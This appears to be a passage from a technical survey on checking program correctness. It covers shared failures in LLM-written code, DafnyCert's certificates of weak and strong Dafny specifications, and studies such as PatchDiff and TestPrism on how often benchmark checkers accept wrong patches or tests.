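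Eckhardt and Lee explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, for example because the specification is easy to misread there. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability $C$ that both fail is

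$$C=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=E^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

If two programs failed independently across inputs, they would both fail on a fraction $E^2$ of them. The variance adds to this unless every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 2 percent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Then $E$ is 1 percent, and under independence two programs would fail together on 0.01 percent of inputs. They fail together on 0.5 percent, 50 times as often.

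Littlewood and Miller extended this model to programs developed by different methods. They replaced the variance with the covariance of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ describe which inputs are hard for each method. The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) applies both models to large pools of programs written by language models.

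The same quantities show exactly how much the lower bound misses. Let $S$ be the probability that two programs return the same wrong output. Programs disagree if exactly one is wrong, which has probability $2E-2C$, or if both are wrong in different ways, which has probability $C-S$. Adding these gives

$$I=2E-C-S.$$

Neither $C$ nor $S$ can be negative, so shared mistakes can only reduce disagreement. They weaken the lower bound but can't raise it above the actual error.

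Zero disagreement, by contrast, means only that $2E=C+S$. The error could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, because the programs could all be correct or could all return the same wrong output as each other on every input. As *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* points out, methods like this one assume that wrong programs fail in varied ways.

### Shared mistakes in programs written by AI

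For their version of the experiment, Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in all. Of these, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screening as in 1986, and 27 of the 48 then made no mistakes on a million inputs.

The other 21 programs often failed together. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 pairs of these 21 programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. That count is possible only if 16 programs share one set of failures and two others share another.

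Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle contains them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several tools.

Some recorded failures were less clear. The specification doesn't settle which of two equivalent methods a program should use to measure an angle, and rounding makes the methods give different results in borderline cases. Some Gemini programs counted as wrong because they used a different method from the reference.

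Majority voting reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But the worst groups still had 419 failures, as would happen if at least two of the three members shared the geometric mistake.

These 48 programs also show that the disagreement rate can be low even when many programs are wrong. An average of 387 failures per million makes $E$ about 0.04 percent, so $I$ is at most 0.08 percent. A tester who compared random pairs from this pool on 299 random inputs would have at least a 79 percent chance of seeing no disagreement. A tester who saw none would correctly conclude that the disagreement rate is at most 1 percent, but 21 of the 48 accepted programs are wrong. Finding the geometric mistake would require many more random inputs or a search aimed at differences in the code.

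Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and kept only programs that passed three basic tests. Of all the programs written, 40.2 percent passed every test and 19.0 percent passed the three basic tests but failed at least one other. So about a third of the programs that this small checker accepted were wrong. The researchers chose problems that were neither very easy nor very hard, so the share would differ on other tasks.

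To measure shared failures, Nogueira and colleagues compared how many tests two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, chance alone would give two shared failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. If they share all four, the score is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Programs from the same model scored higher than programs from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80 on ordinary inputs. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

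The score assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the excess may reflect difficult tests rather than a common misunderstanding. Two programs can also fail the same test with different outputs, and comparing them would still reveal that at least one is wrong. The scores therefore don't show how often comparison would miss a mistake. The results for Claude 4 are more direct evidence of that, as are those of Richter and Papadakis, who counted tasks on which all of a model's programs were wrong in the same way.

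Using several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much majority voting among three programs would improve reliability if failures were independent. Groups from a single model achieved 27 percent of that improvement, and groups from several models achieved 44 percent. Someone testing a checker should therefore draw candidates from several models, particularly models that tend to fail on different inputs. The search should concentrate on edge cases, where accepted programs are most likely to share a mistake and a single program that disagrees is most valuable.

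## DafnyCert proves that a specification accepts two different programs

Every measurement so far depends on which programs someone generated. A formal specification can avoid this dependence because it defines in logic which outputs are acceptable. One can therefore search directly for a second acceptable output, or prove that there is none.

### How a verified program can still be wrong

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write a specification for each method, consisting of preconditions on its input and postconditions on its output. The verifier uses an SMT solver to try to prove that the method finishes and meets its postconditions on every input that meets its preconditions. A finite test suite cannot establish this when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

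The proof covers only what the postconditions state. For the second-largest-number task, suppose the precondition requires at least two numbers and the postcondition requires only that the result be one of them. Dafny versions of `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `xs[-2]` both satisfy this specification, and so does a program that returns the first number in the list. The proof for `xs[-2]` would be valid, but the program would still return 1 instead of 2 on `[3,1,2]`.

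*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes cases where Dafny verified a method against a specification written by a language model, but tests failed because postconditions were weak or missing.

### Weak and strong specifications

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give a precise definition of a weak specification. Let $P(x)$ mean that input $x$ meets the preconditions, and let $Q(x,y)$ mean that output $y$ meets the postconditions for that input. The permitted outputs for $x$ are

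$$A(x)=\{y : Q(x,y)\}.$$

A specification is strong if some input satisfies $P$ and every such input has exactly one permitted output. It is weak if at least one input that satisfies $P$ has more than one permitted output. The output includes any changes the method makes to data it was given. These definitions assume deterministic methods, so they don't cover randomised algorithms.

The specification above is weak because it allows 1, 2 or 3 as the result on `[3,1,2]`. If duplicates count, two more postconditions make it strong: at least two positions in the list must hold a number greater than or equal to the result, and at most one may hold a greater number. On `[3,3,1]`, only 3 meets both.

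If only distinct values count, the precondition has to change too, because no output would be acceptable on `[3,3]`. Silva and colleagues call a specification infeasible if it allows an input that has no acceptable output. Dafny can't verify any program against such a specification, which at least alerts the programmer to the conflict between the precondition and the postcondition.

### A program that always returns 0

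For each specification, DafnyCert tries to produce a certificate, which is a file that anyone can check by running Dafny. A certificate of weakness contains a second program and an input called a witness. Dafny must verify both the original and the second program against the unchanged specification, and the two programs must give different outputs on the witness. The specification then permits both outputs, so it is weak.

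Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a method called AddMinimumRungs. It takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take, and it should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. The preconditions require at least one rung, positive heights in strictly increasing order, and a maximum step of at least 1. The only postcondition is that the result must not be negative.

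DafnyCert replaced the method body with `result := 0`. Dafny verified this program because 0 isn't negative. The witness is a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original program returns 462, which is correct because the climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462. The replacement returns 0.

This conclusion needs fewer assumptions than the earlier inference from disagreement. The specification permits both 462 and 0 whether or not the task has a single correct answer, but we can call that a mistake only if we know what the task was meant to require. The witness is also easier to check than in AlphaCode or DiffCodeGen, because Dafny can compile the preconditions into a test that runs before each program.

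That test depends on the preconditions being correct. If the preconditions for the second-largest-number task allowed lists of one number, `[5]` could be a witness even though the task excludes it.

### Proving that no second output exists

For a certificate of strength, DafnyCert writes a short method, called a harness, that calls the original method twice on equal inputs. Dafny then has to prove that the two results are equal. This would be trivial if Dafny looked at the method's code, since a deterministic program always gives the same result. But when Dafny verifies a call, it relies only on the called method's specification. It must therefore prove that

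$$P(x)\land Q(x,y)\land Q(x,y')\implies y=y'$$

for all $x$, $y$ and $y'$.

The strong specification for the second-largest number passes this test. Suppose it permitted two results on the same list, $r$ and a larger number $r'$. At least two positions would then hold numbers greater than or equal to $r'$, and therefore greater than $r$, but at most one position may hold a number greater than $r$. So the specification can't permit two results.

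Dafny sometimes needs help to find such arguments. One method in the study, addPairwise, returns the sums of neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Its specification fixes the length of the result and the value of every element, but Dafny did not infer that two results with the same length and elements must be the same sequence. The certificate therefore adds a proof hint that compares the two results element by element.

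A certificate of strength covers every program that Dafny could verify against the specification, including programs nobody has written, so the accepted-pair disagreement rate must be zero for any pool and any distribution of valid inputs. By contrast, the synthesis method of Jha and colleagues could rule out a second behaviour only among programs built from its library of components.

A certificate can come from DafnyCert, a person or a language model, because a separate validator checks it. The validator confirms that the original method and specification are unchanged, rejects any unproved assumptions, and runs Dafny again. A faulty search can therefore miss a certificate, but it can't make the validator accept a false one.

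Both kinds of certificate still rely on the validator, Dafny's verifier and its solver being correct, and certificates of weakness also rely on Dafny's compiler. Contradictory preconditions are a further problem for certificates of strength, because no input satisfies them and Dafny can then prove anything about the outputs. The validator checks for this by having Dafny try to prove `false` at the end of the harness, and rejects the certificate if the proof succeeds. But Dafny may miss a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues have to assume that specifications certified strong have preconditions that some input satisfies.

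### Searching with mutants

DafnyCert first tries to prove that a specification is strong, and searches for evidence that it is weak only if that fails. It compiles the method to Python and uses Hypothesis, a Python testing library, to generate up to 200 inputs that meet the preconditions. Random arrays are rarely in strictly increasing order, so DafnyCert recognises common preconditions like this one and builds suitable inputs directly. This gave it at least one valid input for 96.4 percent of methods, compared with 87.8 percent when it generated inputs by type and discarded the invalid ones.

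To find a second program, DafnyCert makes small changes to the original with the tool from *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025). Dafny then tries to verify each changed program, or mutant, against the original specification. A mutant that passes may still behave exactly like the original, so Amaral had to examine passing mutants by hand, and found five weak specifications this way in a study of 794 Dafny programs. DafnyCert instead runs the passing mutants on the generated inputs and looks for an output that differs from the original's.

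Silva and colleagues added nine kinds of change to MutDafny's 40, then selected 12 of the 49. On a sample of methods, these 12 together found as many weak specifications as all 49 did. They produced 22.7 percent as many mutants as the full set.

Replacing the whole method body with default outputs, as in AddMinimumRungs, was especially productive. This change alone exposed 68.7 percent of a sample of 431 weak specifications. Most of the specifications in the sample therefore accepted a program that did no work, rather than just missing some rare corner case.

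Comparing independently generated programs might never reveal such a gap. A programmer asked to count missing rungs is unlikely to write a program that always returns 0. Twenty correct programs would agree on every input, even though the postcondition checks almost nothing. Mutants are useful here because they don't have to be sensible attempts at the task.

For the same reason, a mutant doesn't show that anyone would write the wrong program. A certificate of weakness proves that a specification could accept a mistake, while the disagreement rate measures how often programs from a particular source differ after passing the specification, so a specification can do badly on one and well on the other.

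Independent programs are better than mutants at revealing differences in interpretation, such as whether duplicates count. Mutants also keep the original's loop invariants, statements about each pass through a loop that Dafny needs for its proof. If an edit breaks one, Dafny rejects the mutant even if its final output would have met the postcondition. A program with a different algorithm can have its own invariants.

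Mutation scores can mislead in both directions. Of the 72 strong specifications that DafnyCert failed to certify, 61 had at least one surviving mutant. Since a strong specification permits only one behaviour, those mutants must have been equivalent to the original program. Conversely, 21 weak specifications rejected every mutant that DafnyCert tried.

A language model can also write a rival to exploit a gap in the specification. Silva and colleagues gave a Claude Code agent 336 methods that DafnyCert had failed to certify, along with a detailed prompt and seven worked examples. The agent could run the validator and correct its mistakes. It produced a valid certificate for every method, for $0.27 each on average. At least 264 of these were certificates of weakness, so the agent had found a second program and a witness where mutation had not.

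### Results on 3,910 methods

VeriEquivBench, which consists mainly of LeetCode problems that language models translated into Dafny, supplied 3,692 of the methods. The other 218 came from Dafny-Synthesis and are based on problems from MBPP.

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified automatically | 515 | 3,055 | 3,570 |
| Certified by hand or by the agent | 72 | 268 | 340 |
| Total | 587 | 3,323 | 3,910 |

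DafnyCert certified 91.3 percent of the methods automatically, using 58 hours of computing time. Among the weak specifications it missed, it found no valid input for 107 and no difference in output for 145. For the other 16, the search failed earlier. Most of the strong specifications it missed needed a proof by induction, which Dafny couldn't find by itself.

Overall, 85 percent of the specifications are weak, but this isn't an estimate of how common weak specifications are in practice. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) deliberately included an incomplete specification for each problem in *VeriEquivBench*, because the more complete one usually failed to verify. The methods are also small and self-contained, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder to handle.

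Both benchmarks already labelled specifications as strong or weak, and DafnyCert's certificates contradict 16.3 percent of those labels. Some of these conflicts arise because VeriEquivBench gives one label to a whole file, so a strong specification in a file labelled weak gets the wrong label.

Files with only one method avoid this problem. In these files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2 percent) are certified weak, and 88 of the 1,175 labelled weak are certified strong. The "strong" label describes how a specification was made. A language model first translated each problem description into a specification, which got the label "strong" whether or not anything could be verified against it. The model then wrote verified code with its own specification, which got the label "weak".

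Silva and colleagues compared ten of the 88 specifications in the second group with their problem descriptions, and all ten matched. In five cases, the supposedly strong specification for the same problem had no postcondition at all.

The 70.2 percent figure probably overstates the error rate among all of VeriEquivBench's "strong" specifications. The study excluded 2,612 methods that Dafny couldn't verify, and programs are easier to verify against weak specifications than demanding ones. Methods whose specifications have no postconditions were especially likely to remain in the sample.

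People assigned the labels in Dafny-Synthesis, and these labels are much more accurate. Of the 185 specifications they labelled strong, DafnyCert certifies 19 (about 10 percent) as weak. This is still a substantial error rate for labels that researchers use to evaluate other tools.

### Uniqueness checks without a witness

DafnyCert's harness builds on the equivalence score that Zeng and colleagues introduced with VeriEquivBench. To earn the score, a program must satisfy its specification, and the specification must permit only the program's output. Dafny checks the second condition by trying to prove that any output that meets the postconditions equals the program's output.

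For example, suppose a method returns the larger of $a$ and $b$, but its postcondition requires only a result of at least $a$. Dafny can't prove that every such result equals the program's output, so the method doesn't get the score. A certificate of weakness would also show that the postcondition accepts a different program. One such program always returns $a$, so with $a=1$ and $b=5$ it returns 1 instead of 5.

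Without such a witness, a failed proof is hard to interpret. For example, one Dafny-Synthesis method that squares the elements of an array has a strong specification, but the equivalence check fails. The check creates an arbitrary array to represent the permitted output, and Dafny loses the information about that array's contents when it verifies the method call. DafnyCert avoids this by calling the method twice. Its harness proved 515 of the 587 strong specifications, while the equivalence check proved 453.

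*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) makes the related criticism that VeriEquivBench's reliance on Dafny's automatic solver limits how complex a specification it can check. A low score may therefore reflect the solver's limits as well as the specification's quality.

*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check while writing specifications for C programs. It calls a function twice with the same arguments and tries to prove, using the verifier Frama-C/WP, that the return values are equal. If the proof fails, a language model uses the failed proof and any counterexample from the verifier to decide whether to strengthen the specification.

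This is a sensible use of uncertain evidence, because the model can examine the problem before acting. But the counterexample isn't a second verified program, and the verifier may have caused the failure. The check also covers only return values, while C functions often deliver results by changing memory. Such changes could also cause a false alarm. If a function adds 1 to a stored counter and returns the new value, two calls in a row should return different numbers. DafnyCert avoids both problems by giving each call its own copy of the data and comparing the changes as well as the return values.

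*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a system that can detect a weak specification without a second program. It works in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. LeetProof takes a test input with its expected output, then tries random outputs and small variations on the expected one. If a different output also meets the postcondition, LeetProof reports that the specification is too weak.

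In one example, a program should decide whether an array is a rotated version of a sorted array. The postcondition requires the array to have this property if the result is true, but places no condition on a false result. On `[1,2,3]`, the right answer is true, but LeetProof quickly finds that the specification also permits false. A program that always returned false would satisfy it.

The LeetProof team applied this check to two published collections of Lean specifications, VERINA and CLEVER. They found postconditions that were too weak in 12 of VERINA's 189 specifications, with some help from an automated prover, and in 16 of CLEVER's 161. The random checks found 13 problems of various kinds in VERINA in nine minutes, while checking equivalence with the prover took about eight hours.

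When LeetProof finds a second permitted output for an input, we can construct a second program that returns that output on that input and runs the original program on every other input. Silva and colleagues suggest that DafnyCert could be improved in a similar way in the future, by building mutants from values that the specification permits instead of relying only on fixed edits to the code.

### When several outputs are intended

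A weak specification can be correct, because some tasks have several right answers. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of searching for a number in a sorted array. In `[10,20,20,20,30]`, 20 appears at positions 1, 2 and 3, counting from 0. A specification that accepts any position holding 20 is weak by DafnyCert's definition. It is wrong if the task asks for the first position, but correct if the task allows any of them. In the second case, making the specification strong would cause it to reject correct programs.

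This happened with LeetProof, whose check assumes that each input has one right answer. In two of 188 cases, its language model wrote a specification with a condition that wasn't in the problem, such as a rule for breaking ties. Programs that met these specifications were still correct, but Lean would have rejected other correct programs that broke ties differently.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by comparing specifications with the task's intended behaviour. They asked language models to write specifications for 581 Codeforces problems, then tested whether each specification accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems. Mistakes included specifications that accepted wrong outputs, rejected correct ones or omitted conditions on the input. Unlike DafnyCert, this evaluation needs examples of correct and wrong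 outputs.

People can disagree about what a specification was meant to guarantee. IronFleet is a verified distributed system written in Dafny. One of its components keeps copies of a service on several machines and processes requests from clients. A client may resend a request that appears to have been lost, so the program recognises duplicates and processes each request only once. Silva and colleagues describe how researchers disabled this feature with a small patch, and the program still verified because the specification had never required the feature.

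This could cause serious problems for an application that relied on the protection. If a client asked a counter to add 1 and the network duplicated the request, the counter could go up by 2. IronFleet's developers already knew that the specification allowed this but didn't consider it a bug. They argued that the application could remove duplicates itself. After the report, they added a comment to the code to clarify the limit of the guarantee.

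The patch proved that the specification permitted both behaviours, but it could not show whether that was a mistake. It revealed a difference between what the developers had promised and what a user might expect, which was worth documenting either way. Gaps in other verified systems have been less debatable. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six such systems, each of which could let an incorrect program pass verification.

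A strong specification can also be wrong. In one Dafny-Synthesis case, the human label was "weak", but the certificate showed that the specification permits only one output per input, which makes it strong by DafnyCert's definition. Silva and colleagues checked the problem description and found that the specification required the wrong behaviour, so the label was reasonable as a judgement about the task.

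The same could happen with the second-largest-number task. One strong specification can count duplicates, and another can ignore them and require at least two distinct values in the list. If the author chose the wrong one, every accepted program would share the mistake.

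## PatchDiff and TestPrism show how often a difference is an error

A change to a real code repository rarely comes with a specification that defines every output. The programmer usually gets a few sentences describing a problem that several behaviours may solve. When two accepted changes behave differently, both may be acceptable, so someone has to read the requirements and decide whether the difference is an error.

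Two studies provide evidence on how such rulings turn out. PatchDiff (2025) compares each program with the developers' own solution, and TestPrism (2026) uses programs already labelled valid or invalid. Researchers can use these solutions and labels to check how reliably a disagreement would indicate an error to a tester who has neither.

### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' patch

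PatchDiff examines SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system receives an issue description and a snapshot of the repository, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench then runs the checker, which consists of the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem themselves.

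The PatchDiff team collected the 877 patches that this checker had accepted from three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had reviewed. The team first ran each project's other existing test files, and 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) failed a test that the developers' patch passed.

PatchDiff then searches for differences that the existing tests miss. It has GPT-4o mini write tests for the functions that the patches affect. A useful test passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff discards tests that enter the project's code through some other function, because they don't test only the affected functions.

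PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove tests with unstable results. It keeps a test that passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other. This rule is rather lenient, because a test that fails at random in 5 percent of runs with either patch would get through about 46 percent of the time. Requiring all 20 runs to fail with the second patch would be safer, though it would miss bugs that appear only occasionally.

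PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 accepted patches, or 29.6 percent, behaved differently from the developers' patches. The team calls these 260 patches suspicious. Only 45 of them had also failed the projects' other tests.

### Twenty-two errors and fifty-one open questions

The team examined 77 of the 260 suspicious patches by hand. One researcher compared each patch with the issue description, the test results and the developers' patch, and discussed ambiguous cases with a second researcher.

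| Ruling | Patches | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch stopped this false error, but it also stopped SymPy from raising an error when a coordinate was imaginary. Six other patches fixed only part of the reported problem.

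Two of the four correct patches differed from the developers' patch only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue. The other two differed on test inputs for which the program's behaviour was undefined.

The uncertain patches differed from the developers' patches in details that neither the issue nor the repository specified. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib raised an error when a user tried to save a figure with Python's `pickle` module, because `pickle` can't save the figure's canvas. The generated patch sets the canvas to `None` when saving and leaves it that way after loading, while the developers' patch makes the canvas available again. Both patches remove the error, which is all the issue required, but a user who needs the canvas would prefer the developers' version.

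Between 29 and 95 percent of the differences are errors, depending on how many of the uncertain cases are errors. Sampling adds a margin of error of up to about 9 points. Leaving out the uncertain cases would give 22 errors in 26 differences, or 85 percent, but that figure would be misleading. The researchers could rule on those 26 because the requirements covered them, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion among differences the requirements don't cover.

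Another 23 accepted patches failed the projects' other tests, although PatchDiff found no difference for them. Counting these as wrong too, we get a range of 11 to 31 percent wrong for all 877 accepted patches. The PatchDiff paper reports the lower end, 11.0 percent, and estimates that such patches inflate the three systems' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. Most of the gap between the two ends comes from questions that the issues left unanswered.

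A tester who didn't know which patches the developers wrote could still use the generated tests to show that the two patches in each pair behave differently. For the 22 incorrect patches, the tester could also establish from the issue and the surrounding code that the checker had accepted a mistake. But the tester would probably leave more cases uncertain than the PatchDiff researchers, who could use the developers' patch as evidence of what the developers wanted. Pairs of generated patches might also disagree less often, because both can contain the same mistake.

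### Rulings by stronger tests and by maintainers

The three systems in the PatchDiff study solved 53 to 62 percent of the tasks by SWE-bench's count, and newer systems score higher. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests and ran them on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78 percent. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

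Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as semantically wrong, which is correct only if the new tests check nothing beyond the requirements. For example, a test that loaded a Matplotlib figure and used its canvas would reject the generated patch described above, and a count of rejections would include that patch as an error.

A project's maintainers can answer questions that an issue leaves open. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses maintainers' decisions about whether to merge patches that pass the benchmark's tests. METR does not interpret the refusals as a fundamental limit on the systems' abilities, because the systems, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their patches after feedback. A refusal also doesn't always mean that a patch behaves incorrectly, since a maintainer may turn down a working patch because it is hard to read.

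### When most disagreements come from invalid inputs

Invalid inputs caused only two of the 77 differences that the PatchDiff team examined, but they can be far more common. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied programming-contest problems with several independently written, accepted solutions. They collected 1,110 generated inputs on which one accepted program ran normally but another failed or gave a different output.

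Two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed a sample of 300 inputs. They saw the problem statement, the public examples and the input, but no programs or outputs, so the programs' disagreement couldn't influence them. Liang and colleagues weighted the sample to represent the full set and found that both reviewers considered 94.41 percent of the inputs invalid and 3.60 percent valid. For the remaining 2 percent, the reviewers disagreed or couldn't give a clear answer.

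Counting all these disagreements as errors by the contest's checker would have overstated the number of errors by a factor of at least 17. The proportion of disagreements that were not checker errors was high partly because of how the inputs were selected. Most contest problems have strict input formats, some of the inputs came from automatic mutation, and the experiment favoured inputs on which known faulty programs failed. A malformed input can make a program fail for reasons unrelated to its bug.

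The 3.60 percent are still useful, because these problems have exact expected outputs and such inputs therefore point to false acceptances.

Liang and colleagues also measured the effect of using one accepted program as the only reference. On 114 problems, adding mutated inputs to the tests seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 11.58 percentage points with one model and 12.57 with another. The researchers then ran two more accepted programs for each problem and removed every test on which either one failed or disagreed with the reference. The gains fell to 2.12 and 2.18 points.

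### TestPrism judges a test suite with ten programs

*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates test suites on a panel of programs instead of a single reference. Its benchmark has 300 tasks in six programming languages, taken from 17 existing benchmarks. Each task has five valid implementations, including the reference, and five invalid ones. Different coding agents wrote all the implementations except the reference, so the mistakes are ones that agents actually make.

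An agent receives the task's requirements and writes a test suite without seeing the panel. Let $b$ be the original program before any change, $V$ the valid implementations and $I$ the invalid ones. Let $a(p)$ be 1 if the suite accepts program $p$ and 0 otherwise, and let $r(p)$ be 1 if it rejects $p$ and 0 otherwise. The suite's score on the task is

$$S=r(b)\prod_{p\in V}a(p)\prod_{p\in I}r(p).$$

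A single wrong verdict makes the product 0. Li and colleagues call the average of $S$ over the tasks the Joint Success Function. The usual measure requires only that the suite reject the original program and accept the reference.

The table shows results for five of the 14 agent configurations, in percent. The column for valid programs excludes the reference.

| Model | Success with the reference only | Valid programs accepted | Invalid programs rejected | Success with all ten |
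|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.67 | 72.67 | 79.33 | 28.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 54.00 | 61.33 | 86.00 | 23.33 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 48.67 | 81.00 | 48.67 | 19.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.00 | 77.67 | 74.33 | 19.00 |
| GLM 5.2 | 39.33 | 44.33 | 90.33 | 10.00 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores best on both success measures, but of its 179 suites that passed the single-reference check, only 84 correctly judged all ten programs in the full panel.

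The middle columns show why neither rate is enough alone. GLM 5.2 rejects over 90 percent of invalid programs, but it also rejects more than half of the valid ones. Some of those rejections may come from broken tests. The benchmark detects certain failures, such as timeouts, but otherwise counts a program as rejected if the test script doesn't report success. A script that crashes from its own bug can therefore count as having rejected every invalid program. Two experts studied 286 unsuccessful attempts by six agents and attributed 15.4 percent of them to errors in how the tests ran.

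Another 34.6 percent of the unsuccessful attempts didn't test some relevant behaviour. For a task about ranking poker hands, one suite never compared three of a kind with a straight that starts with an ace, so it accepted a program that didn't recognise the straight. The remaining half had faulty checks. A suite for a program that splits text into bracketed groups counted the groups without checking what they contained, so it accepted a program that threw valid groups away. Both suites had passed the single-reference check.

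### A larger panel finds more mistakes

For 50 tasks, Li and colleagues expanded the panel to the reference, seven other valid programs and seven invalid ones. They kept the test suites fixed and averaged the results over the best configuration from each of six model families.

| Programs in the panel | Suites that judge all of them correctly |
|---|---|
| Reference only | 49.33% |
| Reference and 7 valid | 37.33% |
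| Reference and 7 invalid | 29.33% |
| All 15 | 23.33% |

A larger panel can only lower the score, because every added program is another chance for a suite to make a mistake. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than the fact that it drops. Among suites that passed with the reference, accepting invalid programs was more common than rejecting valid ones. About 41 percent accepted at least one invalid program, about 24 percent rejected at least one other valid program, and about 12 percent did both.

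This seems to contradict the finding that most agents are better at rejecting invalid programs than at accepting valid ones. But the rates behind that finding include suites that also reject the reference, and such suites often reject everything. The larger panels better represent the suites someone might use.

The last few additions made little difference. Increasing the number of extra valid programs from five to seven lowered the score by 0.8 points, and the same increase in extra invalid programs lowered it by 1.2. A new program helps only if it behaves in a way that the others don't.

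### The labels come from other tests

TestPrism labels a program valid if it passes every test supplied by the source benchmark, and invalid otherwise. Those tests are themselves a checker, so their mistakes become mistakes in TestPrism's labels. This matters because 204 of the 300 tasks come from SWE-bench or similar repository benchmarks, and PatchDiff found many wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted.

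To roughly estimate the possible effect, suppose that 11 percent of the programs labelled valid are wrong and that these mistakes are independent. A task with four alternatives labelled valid would then have a 37 percent chance of including at least one wrong program. A test suite that correctly rejected that program would score 0 on the task.

The actual rate may well be lower. Two experts reviewed each task's requirements and tests, and Li and colleagues excluded tasks with unresolved concerns. Checks and reviews at this stage removed 165 of 773 candidate tasks. The experts' initial judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But reading a test suite is an unreliable way to find what it omits, and Li and colleagues say they did not independently confirm that the source benchmarks were correct.

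A correct program can also be wrongly labeled "invalid" if a source test requires a particular error message that the task doesn't mention. A generated suite then loses the point if it accepts the program, but keeps it if it requires the same message. The 28 percent figure could therefore be too low or too high.

Searching for inputs on which a task's five valid programs give different outputs would expose some of these mistakes. Li and colleagues selected these programs partly because their code differs, which makes them good candidates for such a search. But they compared only the structure of the code, and they don't describe checking whether the programs' outputs differ.

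### TestHelix searches for disagreements between repairs

TestHelix, Li and colleagues' system for writing better tests, does search for disagreements. It has no access to the panel or the reference when it works on a benchmark task. Three agents each separately write a test suite and a repair, a changed program meant to solve the task. Each suite must fail on the original program and pass on the same agent's repair.

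TestHelix then runs each suite on the other agents' repairs. A failure could mean that the repair is incomplete or that the test is too strict. A separate language model compares the tests with the public task description and the original code. It isn't given any of the repairs, so it can't favour one of them.

If different repairs pass the approved suites, TestHelix looks for an input on which they disagree, a step it calls a differential challenge. Any revised tests then go through another round of execution and review. A tester without a reference could use a disagreement in much the same way. The input shows behaviour that the suite doesn't cover, and the public requirements determine what the new test may require.

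The review has a weakness in cases like the Matplotlib one. To block an assertion as unsupported, the reviewer must describe a specific behaviour that the test would wrongly reject and give public evidence that this behaviour is allowed. Under the instructions, it is not enough that the task omits the detail being tested. In that case the reviewer can only record the concern as a suggestion, so a test that demands an unstated detail may be kept.

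The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each version's suite judged the whole panel correctly.

| Version | GPT 5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual coding agent | 23.33 | 24.67 |
| One suite and repair | 20.33 | 21.67 |
| Three pairs, one suite chosen at random | 21.00 | 22.67 |
| Three pairs with cross-checking | 27.67 | 29.00 |
| Five pairs with cross-checking | 28.33 | 29.67 |
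| Three pairs with cross-checking and an improved strategy | 32.33 | 33.33 |

The full system beats the usual agents by 9.00 and 8.67 percentage points. Cross-checking gains 6.67 and 6.33 points over choosing one of three suites at random. The improved strategy, which another model developed on separate training tasks, adds 4.67 and 4.33 more.

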